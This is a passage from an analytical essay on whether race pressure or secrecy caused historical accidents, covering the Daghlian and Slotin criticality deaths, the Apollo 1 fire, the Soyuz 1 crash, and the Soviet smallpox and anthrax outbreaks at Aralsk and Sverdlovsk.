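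On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy metal bricks around a plutonium core by hand. He had returned to the laboratory at night instead of waiting until morning, and was breaking the rules by working without a colleague. He dropped a brick onto the core, and died 25 days later. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He had removed the spacers that normally kept two halves of a metal shell apart, and was holding them open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Slotin was demonstrating the method to Alvin Graves, who stood closest to him. Graves survived a large dose of radiation and later became Bravo's scientific director.

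Neither experiment had to be done that day to keep ahead of a rival. The physicists knew the danger and had nicknamed such work "tickling the dragon's tail". The Manhattan Project had already built a remotely operated plant to separate plutonium, so working from a distance was not new. These deaths are good evidence against the claim that a secure lead makes people careful. Slotin was still using a screwdriver in May 1946, when the United States had the kind of long lead that Aschenbrenner expects a country to use partly for safety.

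The race may still be to blame, since the physicists could have picked up these habits during the war and kept them after the emergency ended. That explanation is plausible and fits Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance. If it is right, rivalry can cause harm long after it has eased, and slowing down isn't enough unless somebody also reviews the methods people adopted in a hurry. Los Alamos tightened its rules after Daghlian's death but let people go on assembling cores by hand. It banned the practice only after Slotin's death, when it moved the experiments to remotely controlled machines, with the operators about a quarter of a mile away.

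## Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1: whether the Moon race caused the deaths

Daghlian and Slotin died when the United States had no nuclear rival, but the four men who died in the Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 accidents were taking part in a race that both sides took seriously. On January 27, 1967, a fire killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee inside Apollo 1 on its launch pad in Florida, during a rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight. On April 24, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed at the end of the first crewed Soyuz flight. The case for blaming the hurry to reach the Moon is much stronger for Soyuz 1 than for Apollo 1, although people often blame it for both accidents.

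### Oxygen on the launch pad

NASA's engineers gave astronauts pure oxygen to breathe mainly because it saved weight. In space the cabin needed only about 5 pounds per square inch (psi) of oxygen, roughly a third of the air pressure at sea level, so its walls could be thin. Low pressure also reduced leaks, and a single gas needed simpler equipment than a mixture. Campbell (2017) argues in *The Apollo 1 Fire* that the early American space programs would not have been feasible without pure oxygen. Adding nitrogen would also have created a risk that a sudden loss of pressure would give the crew the bends.

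On the ground, technicians filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 psi, slightly above the outside air pressure, to check it for leaks. The sealed cabin held more than three times as much oxygen as it would have in flight, and more than five times as much as the same volume of ordinary air at sea level. Ordinary air contains only about 3 psi of oxygen, and most of the rest is nitrogen, which helps to slow a fire.

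The rehearsal was a "plugs-out" test, in which the crew would go through a mock countdown and the spacecraft would then run without its outside cables. The astronauts climbed in at 1 p.m. Radio trouble stopped the countdown ten minutes before the simulated launch, and at 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire. About 15 seconds later the pressure burst the cabin. Toxic gases soon made the men unconscious, and the fire used up the oxygen in less than half a minute, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), whose title uses the mission's official name.

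The inner hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even in normal conditions, it took at least 90 seconds to remove. Outside, five men took turns working by touch in thick smoke and needed about five minutes to open all three hatches. Some couldn't get their gas masks to work, and the masks that did work were inadequate in dense smoke, according to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*.

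That board, which NASA set up immediately after the fire, named six conditions that led to the deaths. Campbell lists the same conditions but groups them into five. The cabin was sealed and full of pressurized oxygen. It contained a lot of combustible material, much of it Velcro. Its power wiring was vulnerable to damage, and so was the plumbing that carried a corrosive, combustible coolant. The crew had no quick way out, and nobody had made adequate plans for rescue or medical help.

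The board never identified what lit the fire. In NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the board said the most probable cause was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin. An executive at North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft, suggested that Grissom had scuffed a wire while moving about. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the board, testified that the investigators had found nothing to support this.

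Nobody had classed the plugs-out test as hazardous. NASA routinely used that label for tests with a fueled rocket, explosives or high-pressure tanks, and for tests in an altitude chamber, which simulates the thin air at high altitude. Apollo 1's rocket had no fuel. The spacecraft had already held pure oxygen at high pressure during its altitude-chamber tests, so NASA had classed testing with the same atmosphere as hazardous in the chamber but not on the pad. The previous September, the astronauts had asked to practice an emergency exit at the end of the plugs-out test because a later test with a fueled rocket would be hazardous.

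The label mattered because the space center's plans for hazardous operations already included many of the emergency measures that the board later recommended, as Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, points out. If the test had been labeled hazardous, firefighters and doctors would have been standing by, though they might still have been too late, given how quickly the crew lost consciousness. The label might have helped more before the test, if it had led someone filling out the paperwork to ask what would burn.

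### What NASA knew about oxygen fires

Engineers had known for years that materials burn more easily in pure oxygen. Campbell notes that the Air Force chose a mixture with 60 percent oxygen for its high-altitude balloon flights for this reason, and that a Navy laboratory recommended no more than 40 percent. Four fires had broken out during American chamber tests with people inside. Three of those tests were of atmospheres planned for NASA's Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, and the crews escaped with smoke inhalation or burns. Three more fires broke out in uncrewed tests of Apollo life-support equipment in the two years before Apollo 1. In 1964, NASA had also published research it commissioned on fire and blast in space cabins.

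Designers had an answer to these warnings. Campbell quotes a 1963 paper on spacecraft atmospheres arguing that adding another gas wouldn't remove the danger, since "any habitable atmosphere will support combustion". That is true, but a second gas would slow the spread of a fire, leaving more time to put it out or escape. Campbell found no published studies of fires in pure oxygen above normal air pressure, the condition NASA created on the pad. After the accident, investigators burned a full-scale mock-up of the cabin and closely reproduced the fire. NASA could have learned a great deal by running that experiment a year earlier, but there is no sign that anyone proposed it.

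NASA officials told the Senate committee that they had believed a fire was impossible because they thought they had removed every ignition source. This belief shaped other decisions. They left out a fire extinguisher because its fumes might poison the crew. They rejected a quick-opening hatch like those on Mercury and Gemini because it might open by accident in space. Campbell connects that choice to the hatch failure on Grissom's Mercury flight. Designers made these choices to protect astronauts, so they were not shortcuts. But the choices left the crew with almost no protection if a spark occurred in a cabin full of wiring.

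Earlier success made it easier to believe that pure oxygen was safe. Mercury and Gemini had both used it without a fire in flight. In earlier tests, Apollo 1's cabin had spent six and a quarter hours filled with oxygen above sea-level pressure, about two and a half times as long as on the day of the fire. The committee blamed "overconfidence and complacency" and could find no other explanation for why hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, had missed the danger. Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance partly fits, although shuttle engineers had seen damaged seals, while none of NASA's earlier oxygen-filled spacecraft had been harmed.

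A Soviet accident could have given NASA another warning. On March 23, 1961, Valentin Bondarenko, the youngest cosmonaut trainee at 24, was on the tenth day of an isolation test in a Moscow chamber with extra oxygen (50 percent according to Siddiqi, 60 according to Campbell). After taking off some medical sensors, he cleaned his skin with cotton soaked in alcohol and threw it away without looking. It landed on a hot plate and caught fire, and the flames spread to his wool suit. The doctor on duty needed several minutes to open the door, and Bondarenko died eight hours later. The first human spaceflight was less than three weeks away, and Soviet officials kept his death secret to protect morale. The public learned of it only in 1986.

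Soviet secrecy about Bondarenko's death probably made only a small difference to Apollo 1. If NASA had known about the death, it might have thought harder about slow-opening doors and flammable clothing. But Bondarenko's chamber was at reduced pressure and held much less oxygen than Apollo 1, so his death would not have shown how dangerous the launch-pad test was. NASA also had most of the same information from American fires. It did not know of a death in a test of a spacecraft's atmosphere, which might have frightened managers in a way that burns and smoke inhalation hadn't. But these managers had already explained away several fires in American laboratories.

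### The case for schedule pressure at NASA

The spacecraft was unfinished when it reached Florida in August 1966, with 113 significant engineering orders still to be carried out. Engineers issued 623 more after delivery. The unit that controlled the cabin's air and cooling went back to the factory twice. Coolant leaked or spilled on six recorded occasions. After the fire, investigators found a wrench socket left in the spacecraft. NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure the evening before the test and another four pages that morning. Nobody completed or signed the pre-test checklist, and managers agreed orally to go ahead.

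It is harder to connect any of this to the fire. The board concluded that the late revisions hadn't contributed to it, and had no positive evidence that leaked coolant had started it. Tests before launch are supposed to uncover faults, and the board didn't consider the amount of repair work necessarily excessive for such a complex machine. It did suspect that the company had shipped the spacecraft too early. Nobody knows what made the spark, so it's impossible to say whether a few more months of work would have prevented it.

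NASA already knew about North American's troubles. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed the Apollo program, led a team that examined the company's problems with schedules, costs and quality. He sent the company a harsh, detailed critique on December 19, more than a year before the fire. NASA told the Senate that these problems had not caused the accident. In additional remarks in the committee's report, Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that Apollo 1's spacecraft had been on the production line when Phillips's team visited, and that several of Phillips's conclusions resembled the review board's. They were careful not to claim a causal link.

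The Phillips report is weaker evidence of recklessness than it first appears, because it shows that NASA noticed its contractor's poor work and demanded improvements. It is better evidence of the limits of outside oversight, since NASA didn't tell the committee about the review until the press had heard of it. Brooke and Percy complained of a "lack of candor" and worried that, without the fire, serious failings might never have come to light.

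The strongest evidence of schedule pressure comes from James Webb, the head of NASA. In November 1967 he told the committee that the redesigned spacecraft drew partly on knowledge that NASA had possessed before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of combustible material as an example of the changes, but it is unclear from his remark whether NASA had known before the fire that it should do this. NASA was also developing a better spacecraft, Block II, whose design already included many of the changes that the board recommended, but Grissom's crew was going to fly in the older Block I. A program with no deadline might well have waited for Block II.

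Still, the record doesn't show that anyone asked for the combustible material to be removed from Apollo 1 and that a manager refused because of the schedule. NASA could also give up a target date. In March 1966 planners considered having Apollo 1 meet a Gemini spacecraft in orbit that November, but soon dropped the idea because the spacecraft would not be ready.

Borman told Congress that the crew had the right to stay out of a spacecraft they thought unsafe, but that "none of us gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft." More time might have produced better wiring and fewer leaks, but NASA would probably still have filled the cabin with oxygen at 16.7 psi and called the test safe. NASA had the facts it needed to recognize the hazard but failed to apply them to an unfueled rocket on the ground.

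### Three failed tests of Soyuz

The Soviet Union designed Soyuz for missions in Earth orbit and possibly to the Moon. Korolev's design bureau built it, and after Korolev died in January 1966 his deputy Vasily Mishin took over the bureau. On the first crewed mission, Komarov would go up alone in one ship, and three more cosmonauts would follow a day later in another. The ships would dock, which no Soviet spacecraft had done before, and two of the three cosmonauts would put on spacesuits, climb across to Komarov's ship and land with him. A crew returning from the Moon's surface might need to make a similar transfer.

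Before that, the bureau tried three times to fly Soyuz without a crew. In November 1966 the first ship lost the propellant for some of its steering jets and couldn't hold steady while its braking engine fired. It came down too far along its path, heading for China, and an automatic 23-kilogram TNT charge destroyed it.

The second attempt, on December 14, failed when the rocket's engines shut down at ignition. About 27 minutes later, with workers back on the pad, a support frame nudged the rocket and tilted it. This triggered the escape rocket meant to pull a crew to safety, and its flames set off an explosion that killed an officer and wrecked the pad. Engineers had tested the escape system three days earlier, but with empty propellant tanks, so they could not have discovered the danger of fire.

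The third ship reached orbit on February 7, 1967. It failed to turn its solar panels toward the Sun, came down on the frozen Aral Sea and sank. Divers helped recover it. Engineers found a 30-by-10-millimeter hole in the bottom of the capsule, caused by a badly fitted plug in the heat shield. According to Siddiqi, a crew would have died, because Soyuz cosmonauts were to return without spacesuits.

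Another uncrewed flight was the obvious next step. In February and March, Mishin and his deputies asked the specialists responsible for each system whether Soyuz was ready for a crew, and most said it was. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that the redesigned heat shield needed more testing, but the majority trusted it.

Their argument for skipping the extra test was that many of the failures were in steering, and a pilot could have taken over the controls. Members of the commission in charge of the flights thought a cosmonaut could have brought the first ship home and a crew could have compensated for the third ship's steering faults. Nikolai Kamanin, the Air Force general in charge of cosmonaut training, noted with some satisfaction that the troubles showed why a spacecraft needed a pilot. Some of this was reasonable, but it made a failed test a reason to put somebody aboard.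 It also did not apply to the hole in the heat shield, which no pilot could have fixed.

The Soyuz hatch was so narrow that a cosmonaut in a spacesuit could barely get out, and climbing into the other ship would be almost impossible. In August 1966 Mishin and a deputy minister had already rejected a wider hatch for the first few ships because it would delay them by months. They moved the life-support pack from the cosmonaut's back to the waist and promised larger hatches later. The hatch had nothing to do with Komarov's death, but officials clearly chose the schedule over a specific improvement.

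### The decision to launch Komarov

The designers' notes and diaries support parts of the popular account of Soyuz 1 and contradict others. In that account, inspectors found 203 defects in the spacecraft, Komarov knew he would die, and Soviet leaders ordered the launch anyway.

The ship had many faults. Siddiqi's *Fifty years later*, in The Space Review, describes a meeting on April 14, nine days before launch, at which specialists reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships. Mishin's notes of the meeting list 29 open issues for the first ship and 20 for the second, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Preparing Soyuz-1 mission*. Anatoly Kirillov, who ran the launch crew, spoke of hundreds of problems found in testing and said the ships were "undercooked". Mishin flew into a rage and told Kirillov that he would teach him how to work. A total of 203 is therefore not absurd, but any total depends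 on whether one counts both ships and includes faults that engineers had already fixed.

When the same officials met again six days later, every specialist declared his system ready and Kirillov raised no objection this time, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Final decision to launch Soyuz-1*. Mishin's outburst may have discouraged him, or his crew may have fixed the worst problems by then. The parachutes had not been among the concerns listed on April 14, when their chief designer, Fyodor Tkachev, reported them ready.

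The evidence of direct orders from above is weak. Some Russian accounts blame Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary who oversaw the space program, for pushing Mishin to fly before a summit of communist leaders in Czechoslovakia. In one, Ustinov threatens to strip Komarov of his medals and rank unless he flies. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* describes the threat as hard to corroborate. A Soviet engineer who later emigrated wrote that the party had ordered the launch and that Mishin was rumored to have objected. Siddiqi thinks this objection unlikely because Mishin himself recommended a crewed flight. In his diary for April 14, Mishin wrote that Ustinov had telephoned with worries about the mission and asked him to call Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader.

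In a 1990 interview Mishin complained that ignorant officials had always hurried him, but he denied that deadlines had led his staff to make mistakes. He said no supervisor would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system. The denial deserves some weight because Mishin could easily have blamed politicians who were dead, but it also spared him from admitting that he had given in to them.

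Komarov seems to have wanted to fly. According to Mishin's notes, Komarov pressed for a quick move to crewed flights at a meeting on January 17, and Mishin's deputy Boris Chertok heard similar impatience from Gagarin, Komarov's backup. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* uses this evidence to argue that no one forced Komarov to take more risk than he wanted. But the meeting took place three weeks before the third ship came back with a hole in it, so it is weak evidence of what Komarov thought in April. Kamanin told officials in March that some cosmonauts had at one point doubted the ship's reliability, but the diaries and notes don't show Komarov trying to refuse the flight.

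In March, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that the Soviet Union would fly only when it was sure of success, and implied that needless haste had killed the Apollo 1 crew. But on April 15 he wrote in his diary that nobody was as confident as they had been before earlier flights. He still saw no "sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch".

Siddiqi thinks the designers felt pressure to launch even without an explicit order. No cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, while NASA had flown ten Gemini crews. May Day was coming, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. When Brezhnev or Ustinov complained about the lack of successes, designers had reason to fear for their jobs. This explanation fits the diaries better than the popular one, but it is harder to disprove because unspoken pressure leaves few records.

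### The flight and the parachute

Soyuz 1 lifted off before dawn on April 23 and had problems almost immediately. One of its two solar panels didn't open, which cut its power and left it lopsided. Of the three systems for pointing the ship, one had stopped working and another was unreliable. Officials canceled the second launch and decided to bring Komarov home early. The first attempt failed when the sensors lost track of the ship's orientation and the control system blocked the braking engine. After another failed attempt, Komarov pointed the ship by hand, in a sequence he had never practiced, and fired the engine at the right time.

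The mission recordings contradict the legend that Komarov died cursing the people who had sent him up. The Space Review describes his last known messages as calm and reassuring. The antennas needed for radio contact during the final fall were in the lines of a parachute that never opened.

A small braking parachute came out as planned, but it couldn't pull the main parachute from its container. The backup parachute then opened underneath the still-attached braking parachute, got tangled in it and never filled with air. The capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometers an hour and burned.

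People who worked on Soyuz have never agreed on why the main parachute stuck. The official commission blamed the container's design. By its account, Soyuz kept its cabin at sea-level pressure, and when the container's lid came off in the thin air 9.5 kilometers up, the cabin air squeezed the container's walls inward and jammed the parachute. Zaitsev (2007) writes in *The First Soyuz Mission Forty Years On* that the braking parachute should have needed no more than 1,500 kilograms of force to pull out the main parachute, but that nearly 2,800 were needed in later experiments.

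Chertok published a different explanation in the 1990s. He had learned that workers baked both ships to harden their protective coating without first putting the covers on the parachute containers. Resin would then have settled inside and left the walls rough and sticky. In *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi considered this the more likely cause, but some of the factory's workers angrily denied it. Mishin believed for years that somebody had packed the parachute badly. A senior designer told Chertok that the parachute was wedged so tightly that it would have stuck even without resin. The squeezing of the container walls and the resin on them could both have contributed.

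The official explanation and Chertok's also apply to the second ship. If Soyuz 1 had worked properly in orbit, that ship would have launched the next day with three more cosmonauts. The Space Review concludes that all four would almost certainly have died on their return, so the solar panel that jammed on Soyuz 1 probably saved three lives.

None of the three uncrewed capsules could have exposed the fault. The first blew up before landing, and the second never flew. The third had a hole in the bottom that let the air pressure equalize, so there was no pressure difference to squeeze the parachute container. At least four drop tests of the parachute system had gone well, but the investigators attributed this to chance. Another uncrewed flight, if it had returned with an airtight cabin, would have tested the parachutes in real conditions for the first time. It might also have landed safely by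 luck, but it was the best opportunity to find the fault.

Prudnikov and the other known dissenters never suspected the parachutes, but their case for a full test flight still holds, because such a flight can catch faults that nobody has thought to look for. Siddiqi calls a fully successful uncrewed flight before a crewed one "a basic and cardinal rule" of the early space race. Mishin and the commission took a safety shortcut by breaking that rule. If they had followed it, the capsule would most likely have crashed with nobody inside.

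### Repairs, stand-downs and publicity

After the fire, NASA strictly limited which flammable materials could go in the cabin and where, which the Senate committee considered the most important improvement. It ordered a quick-opening hatch to replace the one that took 90 seconds to open, added a fire extinguisher and an emergency oxygen supply, and declared every test in pure oxygen hazardous. It switched to a mixture of gases on the pad but kept pure oxygen at 5 psi in flight, because the whole design depended on it. It also created a flight safety office independent of the people running the flights, and Congress ordered NASA to appoint a safety advisory panel.

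The Soviet repairs were narrower. Engineers enlarged the parachute container, made it conical, polished its inside walls, and added a separate system to release the braking parachute. They also began photographing each parachute as workers packed it. Polished walls and photographs would also have guarded against sticky resin and bad packing, so the repairs addressed all three possible causes even though the official report included only one. Siddiqi wonders whether the engineers deliberately fixed a problem they weren't willing to name.

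The factory's staff had good reason to keep quiet. Tkachev, the parachute designer, lost his job in 1968 after two more parachutes failed in tests, although Chertok's version of events would have cleared Tkachev's organization. Another senior designer lost his post even though he had not been directly involved in preparing Soyuz 1. Sagan's account of blame and concealment fits what happened, except that the engineers also repaired the hardware.

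Both countries stopped flying crews until October 1968, about 21 months after the American fire and 18 months after the Soviet crash. Neither rushed back into space to exploit the other's setback, which supports the view that governments protect themselves even in a race. The pause did NASA less harm than it might seem. Campbell notes that it gave the Moon lander and the giant Saturn V rocket time to catch up. NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose by $472 million, or about 2 percent, and the Moon landing still met Kennedy's deadline.

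The Soviet Union lost more. Siddiqi writes that the crash stopped all three of its main crewed projects and ended any realistic hope of landing a cosmonaut on the Moon by late 1968. After the explosion in December 1966, the bureau had needed eight weeks to fly the next uncrewed ship. Mishin and his colleagues therefore saved perhaps two months by skipping an extra test, but lost 18 months when the crewed flight failed. This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that precautions always slow a team down.

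The US government told the public far more than the Soviet government did. NASA's own people held six of the eight seats on its review board, and NASA removed an engineer from North American who had attended several meetings. The board's report was still harsh and detailed. The board delivered it within ten weeks of the fire, and the Senate committee examined it in public hearings. The Soviet news agency announced Komarov's death after 12 hours, saying that he had completed his program and died because the parachute's lines had twisted. Most of the details stayed secret for decades.

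### How much the race explains

A close race doesn't force people to skip tests. The Soviet program had tested more carefully during an earlier close race, in early 1961, when NASA was only weeks from launching an astronaut. Korolev still flew two successful uncrewed tests of the final spacecraft before putting Gagarin in it, although he launched one of them before finishing the ground tests. When he suggested timing Gagarin's flight for May Day, Nikita Khrushchev refused. On the American side, the rocket designer Wernher von Braun insisted on one more uncrewed test, which delayed the first American flight until early May, after Gagarin's.

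By 1967 the Soviet Union had fallen behind, Korolev was dead, and Brezhnev seems to have welcomed a spectacular flight near a holiday. The rule about testing had begun to weaken before Korolev died. In 1965 he sent up the first spacewalker without a fully successful test flight, and the mission ended safely. Kamanin wrote that Korolev's optimism had spoiled his colleagues. After a run of good luck, they underestimated the danger, as NASA's managers had with oxygen.

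The timing of the two accidents also weakens the argument that Soviet officials had to hurry because of the Americans. By April 1967 NASA's review board had called for a long list of repairs, and no American crew was going to fly for many months. Mishin could have spent two months on another test without falling further behind in crewed flights. Soviet leaders may have seen the American pause as a chance to catch up, but they didn't have to launch before May Day to take advantage of it. Soyuz 1 is therefore some evidence against expecting a team with time to spare to use it on safety.

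Rivalry still deserves a large share of the blame for Komarov's death. If the United States had not flown ten Gemini missions, Soviet leaders would have had much less reason to mind a two-year gap, and an anniversary flight would have mattered less. But the embarrassment led to a fixed date because of Soviet politics, and a majority of engineers approved a crewed flight without the test. Siddiqi also blames a system that discouraged dissent, with good reason, since at least three people objected at different stages and each was outvoted.

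At NASA the race probably played a smaller part. Even without a Soviet rival, engineers would have wanted a light spacecraft, so pure oxygen would still have tempted them. Kennedy's deadline probably helped put Grissom's crew in an unfinished Block I spacecraft instead of a Block II, and Webb's testimony suggests that the deadline also delayed some known improvements. The Senate committee defended the deadline even after the fire, arguing that without a schedule the program would take ever more time and money. Brooke and Percy answered that the date was "more incentive than directive", and that landing in the 1970s for the sake of safety would be no disaster.

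NASA worked largely in the open and still lost a crew, so secrecy can't be the main explanation for both accidents. The warnings about oxygen were in published journals. Openness helped more after the fire, when Congress could question Webb, learn about the Phillips report and insist on a safety panel. Soviet engineers had no outside body like Congress to turn to when their colleagues outvoted them.

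## Soviet bioweapons accidents and the effect of secrecy

Soviet space engineers who lost an argument had nobody outside to appeal to. The biological weapons program was even more secret, because the Soviet Union, which acknowledged its space program, never admitted that this one existed. Investigators have tied it to two outbreaks among civilians, beyond reasonable doubt for anthrax in 1979 and more tentatively for smallpox in 1971. Nobody has shown that a deadline caused either outbreak, and by then the United States had given up its own biological weapons. The outbreaks are therefore better evidence of how secrecy affects safety than of how haste does.

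### A program nobody could admit to

Until 1972, the Soviet Union kept its bioweapons program secret for ordinary military reasons. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, point out that the program broke no international law at the time, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but not their development or storage. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned development and storage as well. After it took effect in 1975, anyone who disclosed an accident in the program would also have revealed that the state was violating it.

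The treaty included no way to detect violations. Britain's draft had provided for on-site verification, but Leitenberg notes that the Americans and Soviets removed that provision when they negotiated the final text.

Parts of the Soviet government also kept the program secret from one another. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Richard Nixon to give up biological weapons, describes an example in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Treaty members had agreed to report the locations of their high-containment laboratories, but the Soviet Defense Ministry wouldn't give the foreign ministry the coordinates of one in Sverdlovsk. A Soviet diplomat in Geneva took Meselson out onto a porch and asked him for the coordinates. Meselson had them from the CIA, and the Soviet Union then reported the laboratory's location.

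### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons program on November 25, 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to end its own. According to Zilinskas, most of the documents explaining Nixon's decision are now public, but all the Soviet documents on the decision to continue remain classified. Evidence of Soviet beliefs therefore comes mainly from interviews and memoirs.

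Some Soviet officials thought the Americans had never stopped developing biological weapons, and American agencies gave them reason to. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a covert offensive program was continuing. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and that it ended by the middle of that year. The Soviet leadership approved the great expansion of its own program a few months later.

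The trick may not have caused the expansion. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's joint history calls it "a horrendous mistake", and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarizes their view that it may have reinforced an existing belief. But Leitenberg later told Congress that his interviews with Soviet officials and weapons scientists had convinced him that it did not affect the decision. He also found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he obtained. That is weak evidence because the papers begin in 1986, but Soviet intelligence also never located a site where the supposed American program could have been operating.

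Ken Alibek, the former deputy chief of Biopreparat, says in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that he strongly believed the United States had an active bioweapons program until he toured its abandoned facilities in 1991. He also says that the general in charge of the military side told subordinates on the same trip that he would fire them if they found no evidence of a program. Alibek reported that there was none, and soon resigned. If his memory is right, many of the scientists sincerely believed in the American program, but at least one of their superiors needed there to be one regardless of the facts.

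### Smallpox at Aralsk

In July 1971 a research ship, the *Lev Berg*, left the port of Aralsk in Soviet Kazakhstan to study environmental damage to the Aral Sea. Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the same sea, was the main Soviet site for open-air tests of biological weapons. The ship returned on August 11. Around then, a 24-year-old fisheries scientist from the crew developed a fever and then a rash. Her doctor did not recognize smallpox, which the Soviet Union had not seen for ten years. She recovered and left for the republic's capital. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill on August 27, and a hospital doctor first suspected smallpox on September 21, nearly six weeks after the ship returned.

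Ten people caught the disease and three died, a 23-year-old woman and two babies, none of whom had been vaccinated. Once doctors had the diagnosis, officials vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds and stopped almost all travel in and out of the city. But they did not notify the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required it. The official report stayed secret until a Kazakh scientist gave a copy to Tucker and Zilinskas's research center, which published a translation in June 2002.

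The report suggests that the scientist caught smallpox ashore at the end of July, in one of the towns where the ship called. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories who analyzed the report for the same publication, found that its dates conflict with this explanation. Smallpox usually takes 11 to 15 days to produce symptoms, so the report's date of August 6 for the start of her illness would put her infection in late July, before the ship reached any of those towns. When Zelicoff telephoned her in 2002, she said she had become ill only after getting home, on August 11 or 12, and that the women on the ship had not been allowed ashore. Her date fits her brother's illness better, and it also fits an infection around July 30, when the ship was probably just south of the island.

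Pyotr Burgasov, a former senior Soviet health official, had already given this explanation to a Moscow newspaper in November 2001. He said that the army had exploded a smallpox weapon on the island and that the ship had come within 15 kilometers, inside the 40-kilometer limit. He telephoned Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who ordered him not to say another word about it. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reports that hardly anyone noticed the interview until the official report surfaced.

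Burgasov was in a position to know, and he had nothing obvious to gain by confessing. But he wrongly said that everyone infected had died, and he had spent years promoting a false explanation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The timing of the woman's illness doesn't rule out the official explanation, because the ship called at two towns on July 29 and 31. Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover make this point in comments that Tucker and Zilinskas published with the report, and add that records of the wind, the ship's course and the island's activities would help to settle the question. Without those records, the case for a weapons test depends heavily on the woman's memory, 31 years later, that she had stayed on board.

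Zelicoff also treats the failure to notify the World Health Organization as a sign of a sinister cause. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Soviet officials often hid ordinary epidemics to protect the country's image. Tucker and Zilinskas are probably right that a field test was the likely source, but nobody has proved it.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In 1979, Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) was an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. A military microbiology institute called Compound 19 stood in the south of the city. That April, people living and working nearby began to arrive at hospitals with fevers and trouble breathing, and many died within a few days. On April 11, laboratory tests identified anthrax, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from infected animals and that doesn't normally spread from person to person.

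Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented this explanation in the United States, saying that 96 people had fallen ill and 64 had died. The explanation was partly true, because sheep and cattle south of the city had died of anthrax that spring. But officials made the explanation hard to check. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Biological Weapons Threat* (1999) says doctors were not allowed to record the diagnosis officially, and local medical officials later said the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records.

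American intelligence agencies suspected Compound 19. When they reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around it, according to the National Security Archive. They also found that Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov, who had overseen the space program when Komarov died, had visited the city.

But the tainted-meat story persuaded some capable people. The CIA asked Meselson for help in 1980, and he thought the Soviet explanation was plausible. According to textbooks, anthrax took five to seven days to develop, but people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for six weeks. A cloud of bacteria would have blown past in a day, while tainted meat could be kept in a refrigerator and eaten later. Meselson also noticed that four of the villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, but thought a highway might explain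 it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the evidence for the American version "largely discredited".

In 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons program. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. But he gave no details, and the chairman of his own committee on biological disarmament soon expressed doubt. Russian officials later went back to denying that the program had been offensive. Finding out what had happened therefore required evidence independent of official statements.

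### Where the victims were on April 2

For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993. They did not have the hospital records, so they started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which brought the count to 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

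Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with survivors or their families. The most useful question was where each victim had spent the day in early April. The researchers mapped the locations of 66 people, including survivors, so this group is not the same as the 66 who died. Sixty of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Eighteen of the known victims worked at one ceramics factory in the strip.

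Five of the exceptions were men who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes for army reservists at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday, April 2, and the men went home every evening, so if they breathed in the bacteria at the base, they did so during the day that week.

The researchers then obtained archived weather records from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and the first known illness on April 4, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2, for nearly the whole day, and it seldom blew that way again in April. The six villages where animals died lay along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers from Compound 19, and the first confirmed animal deaths came on April 5. Tainted meat could not explain why the human and sheep cases fell along a line that matched one day's wind.

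The study also explained the long delays before some people fell ill, which had misled Meselson in 1980. If everyone breathed in the anthrax spores on April 2, the most common delay before symptoms was nine or ten days and the longest was 43. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that the spores can survive in the lungs for weeks.

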